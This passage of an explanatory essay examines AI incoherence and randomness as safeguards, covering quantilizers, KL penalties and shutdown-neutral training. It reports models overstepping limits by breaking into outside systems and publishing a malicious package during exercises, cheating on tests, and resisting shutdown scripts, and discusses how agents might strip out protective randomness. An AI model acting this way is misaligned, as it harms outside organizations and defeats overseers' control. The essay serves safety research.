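The pseudonymous writer Gwern had already attacked the hypothesis in 2023 without disputing the survey. Gwern argued that concluding incoherent AI can't seriously harm people requires assuming that only a more coherent agent can harm a less coherent one, which is plainly false. By the survey's standard, an amoeba is more coherent than a person, but people kill huge numbers of amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. The raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes laws that bind them.

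A weaker version of the argument is only that incoherence makes a powerful agent less dangerous. Gwern asked how fast incoherence would have to grow to offset the growth in power. Sohl-Dickstein had suggested a rough formula in which an agent's effectiveness is its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability grows tenfold while the coherent share falls from 50% to 10%, effectiveness still doubles. The share would have to fall to 5% to cancel the gain.

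Error-incoherence does not measure this share. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models were more accurate even though their error-incoherence tended to be higher. Gwern also doubted whether the correction was needed, because estimates of power may already include the effects of incoherence. A company's market share, for instance, already reflects the time its departments waste working against each other.

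### Random occurrence and random aim

Chance can affect both whether an agent misbehaves in a particular run and what it does when it misbehaves. Suppose two agents each misbehave in 10% of their runs. The first does something different each time, such as deleting a file, e-mailing the wrong person or abandoning the job. The second always copies customer records to the same outside address. If evaluators score each run only as good or bad, both agents have an error-incoherence of 90%. But over 1,000 runs, the second agent sends out the records about 100 times.

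Telling such agents apart requires examining what they did in the failed runs, and recent incidents at Anthropic allow this comparison. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems. A September report on the models' behavior, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

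All four cases began with a security exercise called capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In four separate runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to the fictional target's. The model usually recognized that the company was real but assumed that the attack was authorized. The failures did not scatter, because the same misleading clue led each run to the same victim.

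### Persistence after a random start

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided within its first 70 actions to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It then worked toward that goal for more than 1,300 actions. It tried many e-mail providers, looked for a phone number to register with and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

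Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan. The model acted outside the exercise in only about 45% of the reruns, so chance may have partly determined whether the attack began. Its goal varied less than its actions. When the record included a clear statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package there, but in 22% of reruns it still pursued the flag by looking for a simulated place to upload the package.

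Another test measured how strongly the model's own recent text influenced it to continue what it was doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An agent that samples its actions can therefore still stick to a plan, because its earlier choices influence its later ones.

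In a third case, an internal research model lost contact with its practice machine and searched for it. It tested whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into neighboring systems. It stopped when it eventually recognized the name of a real company. In reruns, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

That stop was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point for up to ten more actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, only about 6% of such attacks would continue past 500 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop, and Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. Random choice can interrupt a harmful plan as well as a useful one, but only if the choices are independent enough.

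The fourth case began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to end the task, but another configuration error prevented this. It then broke into an outside system, and over the whole run it tried to give up seven more times.

Anthropic found no evidence in any of the cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they were doing. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Most of the harm came from models that kept working on the task when they should have stopped. This differs from both the pursuit of a secret goal and the distraction of the nuclear plant operator.

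These cases can't show what share of AI failures scatter, because Anthropic was searching for break-ins and not for runs that ended in harmless confusion. A later experiment gives a better idea of how often this kind of failure occurs. Anthropic built simulated exercises that the model could not complete within the rules and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action:

| Model | Runs with severe harm | Error-incoherence, treating all runs as one pass-or-fail test |
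|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 69% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 67% |

The two newer models did severe harm much less often, so their failures count as more incoherent. Yet the harmful runs had much in common. The models were trying to complete the exercise, and in every run they had described the situation as fake in some way, which was at least partly right because it was a simulation. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

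### Cheating in some runs and not others

Reward hacking can also be irregular in its timing and consistent in its aim. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates were:

| Model | Cheating rate |
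|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Like an overall success rate, an overall cheating rate does not show how much of the cheating is due to chance. A model that always cheated on one of the 25 scenarios and never on the others would also score 4%. Whether or not the cheating is random, its purpose is to get credit for a task without doing it.

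Gray Swan traces this common purpose to training. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it says a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. Anthropic found some support for this in a simulation based on a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude that it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The training made one particular kind of failure far more likely.

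This fits one part of Hägele and colleagues' account. They expected that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve and their other errors shrink. Reward hacking is a failure of this kind, even if a model does it in only a small share of its runs.

Even a low rate of cheating can make at least one instance likely over many opportunities, and Gray Swan points out that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent has 100 such opportunities and independently has a 0.8% chance of taking each one, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%.

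Britain's AI Security Institute found that models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder reports that every leading model in the tests tried to cheat. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The institute warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

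## Randomness built in as a safeguard

The random choices described so far are mostly by-products of how people build agents. Two proposals add randomness deliberately, to limit what an agent will do to pursue a badly chosen goal. In one, the agent draws its actions from a distribution that people trust. In the other, developers train the agent to choose at random how long it keeps running.

### How a quantilizer chooses

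Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It addresses the problem that people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If causing a crash is the most profitable option, an agent that always takes the best-scoring action will do so.

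A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human professional, would take each action. It ranks the actions by estimated value and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then draws one of these in proportion to its base probability. Here is a trading agent with q set to 10%:

| Action, highest estimated profit first | Trusted traders | 10% quantilizer | Agent that maximizes profit |
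|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and profit from it | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Excellent trade | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Good trade | 16% | 60% | 0% |
| Any other trade | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The cut falls within the good trades, so only 6 of their 16 percentage points are included. If several options tie at the cut, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

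The actions above the cut have a total base probability of q, and the quantilizer has to scale this up to 1. It therefore multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q. An action at the cut gets a smaller boost, and one below it gets no chance at all. So for every action,

quantilizer's probability ≤ base probability / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does, and adding up over all the actions, gives

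quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (base's expected harm) / q

This holds for any ranking, including one that a hostile system chose, because the derivation never uses the estimated values. The derivation does assume that harm is never negative.

Suppose the trusted source would do something disastrous in one decision out of a million. A quantilizer with q at 1% then does so in at most one decision out of 10,000, or about 10% of the time over 1,000 decisions. The table shows how this ceiling changes with q. The last column assumes that the estimated values of the source's actions follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

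| q | Highest risk per decision | Highest risk over 1,000 decisions | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates the source) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 126 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 140 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 151 |

Each step down the table multiplies the risk per decision by ten and adds less value than the step before. These risks are for the worst case, in which every disastrous action ranks above the cut. If all the disastrous actions rank below it, the quantilizer is safer than the people it imitates.

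Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best strategy if nothing is known about the harm except its average under the base distribution. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this result as the important part of the work. Suppose another strategy makes some action 200 times likelier than the base distribution does. If all the harm comes from that action, the expected harm is also 200 times higher. A strategy that guarantees at most 100 times the harm must therefore keep every action within 100 times its base probability, and it gains the most by using this allowance on the best-ranked actions, as a 1% quantilizer does.

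In a simpler method that is almost as good, the agent draws 100 actions from the base distribution and takes the best. It can only choose a particular action if that action is among the 100, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected any particular apple. But someone has to supply a distribution of actions that are nearly all safe, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from.

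Human behavior is the usual suggestion for the base distribution, and it limits what the agent can achieve. If people would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer will find it at most once in ten million. Human behavior also has to be safe enough to start with. If a trusted employee would leak a password once in 200 decisions, a 1% quantilizer could leak a password in half of its decisions.

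People would probably have to use a model that predicts human behavior, and the quantilizer can magnify that model's errors. Suppose no employee would ever disable the alarm, but the model gives this a probability of one in 1,000. A 1% quantilizer could then disable the alarm 10% of the time. But if people nearly always respond to a situation in the same way, a very accurate model leaves the quantilizer with little to choose from.

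Repeated decisions can also defeat the bound. Suppose ten small steps are harmless separately but together give an agent control of a company's accounts. An employee who takes each step 1% of the time, independently, would take all ten once in 10^20 attempts. A 1% quantilizer that chooses each step separately can take all ten with certainty. If it instead draws one complete plan, the sequence is at most 100 times likelier than it was for the employee, which is still practically impossible. But the agent then selects from the best 1% only once for the entire project, so it will be much less capable than one that selects at every step.

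*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and shows that a computer can find the right policy efficiently. The extension relies on costs being independent, but in the ten steps they are not.

### How quantilizers performed in tests

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks. Each agent's score only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In a driving task, the agent scored for being far to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish line. In a walking task, it scored for leaning forward. In a pinball game, it scored normal points, but the designer didn't want it to earn them by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

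Agents that maximized the score did what the designer feared. The driver stayed on the right-hand hill, the walker leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey's quantilizers, which learned by imitating the best-scoring human attempts, beat the maximizers on all three tasks.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the human attempts. A 1% quantilizer did much better than imitation in the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Only the pinball task met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The small sample is a practical difficulty there, because the best 1% of Carey's 380 recorded games is about four games.

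Carey also showed that the guarantee can fail when the score omits benefits as well as harms. The two can cancel out in the trusted source's average, so the average looks acceptable, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. If the missing benefits or harms are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

Some researchers doubt that companies would accept the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making an agent optimize less strongly restricts all of its planning and execution, so the safeguard is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. In a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open question. Drawing 100 samples and keeping the best avoids the need to train one, but it requires a good base distribution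 and 100 times as many samples as a single draw.

### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

Developers already use a related method. When they train a language model on human preferences, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of

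ln(new probability / old probability)

According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the best policy under such a penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This resembles softmax sampling with β as the temperature, except that each output starts from its old probability.

Unlike a quantilizer, this policy has no fixed limit on how much more likely an output can become. Suppose a harmful answer has an old probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly rates it 2 points above every other answer. Its new probability is about seven in a million with β at 1, but 99.8% with β at 0.1.

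Limiting a policy's total divergence from the base distribution doesn't stop it from making a rare action likely, because the limit applies to an average. A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6, and takes a one-in-a-million action at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 38% of the time while keeping the relative odds of all other actions nearly the same.

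In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a more general failure. They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. Whether this failure occurs depends on how fast large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme result falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with the sizes of earthquakes or fortunes.

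To see the effect, suppose a policy gains 10 points of average reward by occasionally giving an answer with an extreme score. The higher the score, the less often it has to give one. The table compares the penalty when the old model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, and when it is exp(−t), which is not:

| Extreme score, t | How often the policy gives such an answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
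|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks toward zero while the gain stays at 10. The policy could gain any amount of reward this way for almost no penalty. Because the extreme scores come from errors, the policy's answers are on average no better than the old model's. "Catastrophic" therefore means that training achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

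If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty leads to better answers. Kwa and colleagues tested two small reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Their search for answers with extreme scores found none that a policy could exploit with little divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. They warn that future reward models may differ, and that true value and error are probably not independent in practice.

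The same problem affects quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues proved that selecting answers with very high scores also fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, because nearly all of those answers have high scores due to error. A quantilizer with a very small q would then do no better on average than the base distribution, despite taking more risk. The bound on its expected harm would still hold.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the trusted policy is a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. The person's behavior is hard to predict in unfamiliar circumstances, so a good predictor gives some probability to things the person would never do. A capable agent can look for such circumstances, where the penalty for bad behavior is low. Today's systems are too weak to show exactly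 this failure, but when Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with such a penalty, they found signs that the theory is relevant in practice.

"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes replacing the rule in its title with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The first rule allows any action the person might take, while the second requires the agent to avoid any action the person might refuse to take. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the model has little idea what the person would do.

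Laidlaw and others suggested a penalty that compares the situations two policies lead to instead of their individual actions. This would help with harmful plans made of ordinary steps, but Kwa and colleagues say their result applies to this penalty too.

### Training an agent to toss a coin over shutdown

The second design limits only an agent's resistance to shutdown. An agent may have a reason to resist because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Thornley proposes to remove this reason by giving the agent the incomplete preferences described earlier. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between a shorter run and a longer one.

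*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Training therefore aims to produce an agent that randomly picks how long it will run and then does as well as it can in that time.

One test of this safeguard used gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time to collect coins. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown by four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 without the delay and 3 with it, so an ordinary agent learns to press the button every time.

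The researchers instead used a reward function called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld. In run number i, the reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (value of the coin / most the agent could collect in a run of that length)

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9. The first part makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has chosen it. The second part makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run.

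For example, after ten long runs and no short ones, another perfect long run earns 0.9^5 = 0.59, while a perfect short run earns 0.9^−5 = 1.69. An agent that remembered the earlier runs would alternate. Because the researchers prevent it from knowing which run it is in, its best strategy is to toss a coin each time. Over a series of two runs, perfect play earns an average of 2.001 if the agent tosses a fair coin and 1.949 if it chooses the same length both times.

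The results are measured by neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each with equal probability, about 0.5 for an 89–11 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given its chosen length. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under DReST maximizes both.

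After 131,072 runs, the DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90, compared with a neutrality of 0.20 and a usefulness of 0.94 for agents trained with ordinary rewards. The DReST agents didn't need many more runs than the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins. Their neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when the reward for one length was up to ten times the reward for the other, so developers would only need a rough estimate of what each length is worth.

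Thornley and colleagues reject the simpler idea of training agents to prefer short runs, because such an agent might misbehave so that people would shut it down.

### From tossing a coin to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random whether to press a button in a gridworld would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown in the real world. Their reason is that the gridworld agent decides the length of its run directly, without using time or resources, while a real-world agent can usually only change the odds of shutdown and has to use time or resources to do so.

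Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that pays to change the odds of its own random choice to a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin, then pays someone to bias the coin. The person could have chosen the preferred side for free. The researchers expect the training of capable agents to eliminate this kind of self-defeating behavior, though they call the argument somewhat speculative.

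The resulting agent would treat the odds of shutdown as fixed. It would choose one option over another if it is at least as good for every possible length of run and better for at least one. Suppose the agent is writing a speech that will score 4 if shutdown comes early, which has a 60% chance, and 9 if it comes late. It could spend some time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the speech would then score 3 if shutdown comes early and 8 if it comes late. This raises the average score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an expected-utility maximizer would do it. A neutral agent would refuse, because the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

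### Results with neural networks and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones, using two training algorithms. Agents with ordinary rewards had a neutrality of zero with both algorithms, and a usefulness of 0.67 and 0.64. The DReST agents had a neutrality of 0.75 and 0.77, and a usefulness of 0.74 with both. The ordinary agents were more useful on the gridworlds they had trained on, so the researchers suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting, in which an agent learns the details of its training examples instead of the general skill.

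A small Llama model trained on written descriptions of gridworlds was then given the option of influencing a human overseer to get a longer run. It took this option 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on ordinary rewards. This is weak evidence of neutrality, since a model that had only learned to choose at random between two options would also take it about 50% of the time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 2,048 descriptions of office-style tasks. They then presented 500 choices like the one about the speech, in which influencing shutdown always raised the average score but lowered the score for each length of run:

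| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the longer run when it is free | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The chance of paying fell well below 50%, so the models had not simply become more random. They had trained only on free choices between lengths, but what they learned carried over to choices where changing the odds had a cost. The even split is also notable because Gu and colleagues found that models randomize poorly when prompted to.

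However, accidental randomness weakens the safeguard. The trained Qwen model would pay to influence shutdown on fewer than one question in 100 under greedy decoding, but on about 30% of questions when it samples its answers at temperature 1. At that rate, it would pay at least once in ten independent opportunities 97% of the time.

Further tests suggest that the two models learned different things. As the theory predicts, Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, and favored it when it improved the score for every length of run. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when this carried no penalty or improved the score, as if it had learned to leave shutdown alone.

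Qwen's behavior follows the theory but shows a gap in the protection. Neutrality gives an agent no reason to accept shutdown if resisting wouldn't hinder its task. It even gives the agent a reason to resist if resisting would help with the task, for instance because copying itself to another server gives it more computing power. Thornley and colleagues explicitly assume that resisting shutdown always hinders the task at least slightly. Monitoring the agent and securing the servers it could copy itself to could make that assumption more likely to hold.

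### What neutrality could cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. If a short run collects one coin and a long run collects 1,000, an ordinary agent collects 1,000 and a neutral one averages about 500. Both score perfectly on usefulness, because that measure compares only runs of the same length. Thorstad likens this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you didn't pay. That argument ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

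As Thorstad says, there is no upper limit on the number of coins lost, though an otherwise perfect agent with two lengths to choose from loses at most half. With ten lengths, it could lose up to nine-tenths. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but reply that an agent in the real world would not keep making random choices about its tasks. It would work as well as it could while treating the odds of shutdown as outside its control, much as people do their jobs without constantly trying to extend their lives. This works for many tasks, but not when a good assistant should ask for more time or keep a vital service running.

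Thorstad also questions whether the sacrifice is necessary. In one experiment, Schlatter and colleagues found that three leading models from 2025 disabled or avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in the models they tested by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that an agent may accept a clear request to shut down even if it would otherwise prefer to continue, just as a dog drops its food when told to.

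That is a reason to test ordinary instructions first. There is still a case for a backup, because Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality for agents that have learned bad goals and may not care about instructions. However, neutrality might fail to survive training for the same reasons that good goals do. Thornley and colleagues expect neutrality to be easier to teach than good goals, since the length of a run is simple to observe and reward, and they plan to test whether it holds up better in unfamiliar situations.

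### Why accidental noise does not give the same protection

A quantilizer's safety comes from the trusted distribution. Softmax sampling and uniform slips don't use one. Softmax sampling gives no protection against a disastrous action that the agent overrates, and a uniform slip can select an action that no trusted person would ever take.

In the shutdown proposal, the agent randomizes only how long it runs and is supposed to do everything else as well as it can. Adding noise to all its actions would make it worse at collecting coins without making it indifferent to shutdown, so an agent that misses one coin in ten may still block its off switch nine times out of ten.

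Neither design relies on the agent being incompetent. A quantilizer can carry out its chosen plan perfectly, and a neutral agent can be highly skilled in whatever time it has. Both designs could therefore remain useful safeguards as agents become more capable, whereas accidental errors tend to become rarer.

### Whether an agent would remove its own randomness

An expected-utility maximizer with noisy choices has a reason to remove the noise. The earlier softmax agent loses 0.27 per decision, or 270 over 1,000 decisions, so any reliable way of choosing that loses less than that is worth adopting. The agent might lower its own temperature if it can reach the settings, write an ordinary program to make the choices, or pass the work to a more reliable agent.

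An agent designed to accept any result that is good enough might still build a maximizer, because a maximizer would almost certainly produce such a result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this. A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted source would, and this limit covers handing control to a maximizer or editing the program that makes the random draw. If the source would take one of these actions once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer would take it at most once in 10,000.

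The protection depends on actions that remove the randomness being very rare in the base distribution. If the trusted source is an office worker who passes one task in 50 to an AI agent, a 1% quantilizer could pass on every task. Once the randomness is removed, the limit no longer protects the people relying on it in any later decision. If each decision had a one in 10,000 chance of removing the limit, there would be a 63% chance that it was gone after 10,000 decisions.

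A neutral agent seems to have less reason to interfere. It doesn't care whether its run is long or short, so paying to make the choice predictable would be paying to bias the coin. But Wentworth and Lorell's argument that agents can gain by completing their preferences points to an exception. Suppose the agent expects one of two situations, with equal probability:

| | Value of a short run | Value of a long run |
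|---|---|---|
| First situation | 1 | 10 |
| Second situation | 8 | 3 |

If the agent tosses a coin in both situations, its short runs are worth 4.5 on average and its long runs 6.5. Suppose it can instead commit in advance to a long run in the first situation and a short run in the second. Its short runs are then worth 8 and its long runs 10. Each length is still equally likely overall, and the agent does better whichever one it gets. The neutral agent should therefore make this commitment under its own rule.

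The agent would then no longer choose at random. It would extend its run whenever it had a lot to gain, which is when people may most want to be able to stop it. It would balance this by stopping early when it had little to lose. To do this, the agent must be able to foresee its choices and commit to a plan. The experiments on language models gave the models one choice at a time, so they don't show whether trained agents would do this.

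People may remove the randomness before any agent does. A company that runs a quantilizer can get better results by reducing q from 1% to 0.1%, and nothing will seem to go wrong if disasters remain rare. A company whose agent stops halfway through a profitable task will be tempted to retrain it to continue. Keeping either safeguard would require someone to check the setting and have the authority to insist on it.
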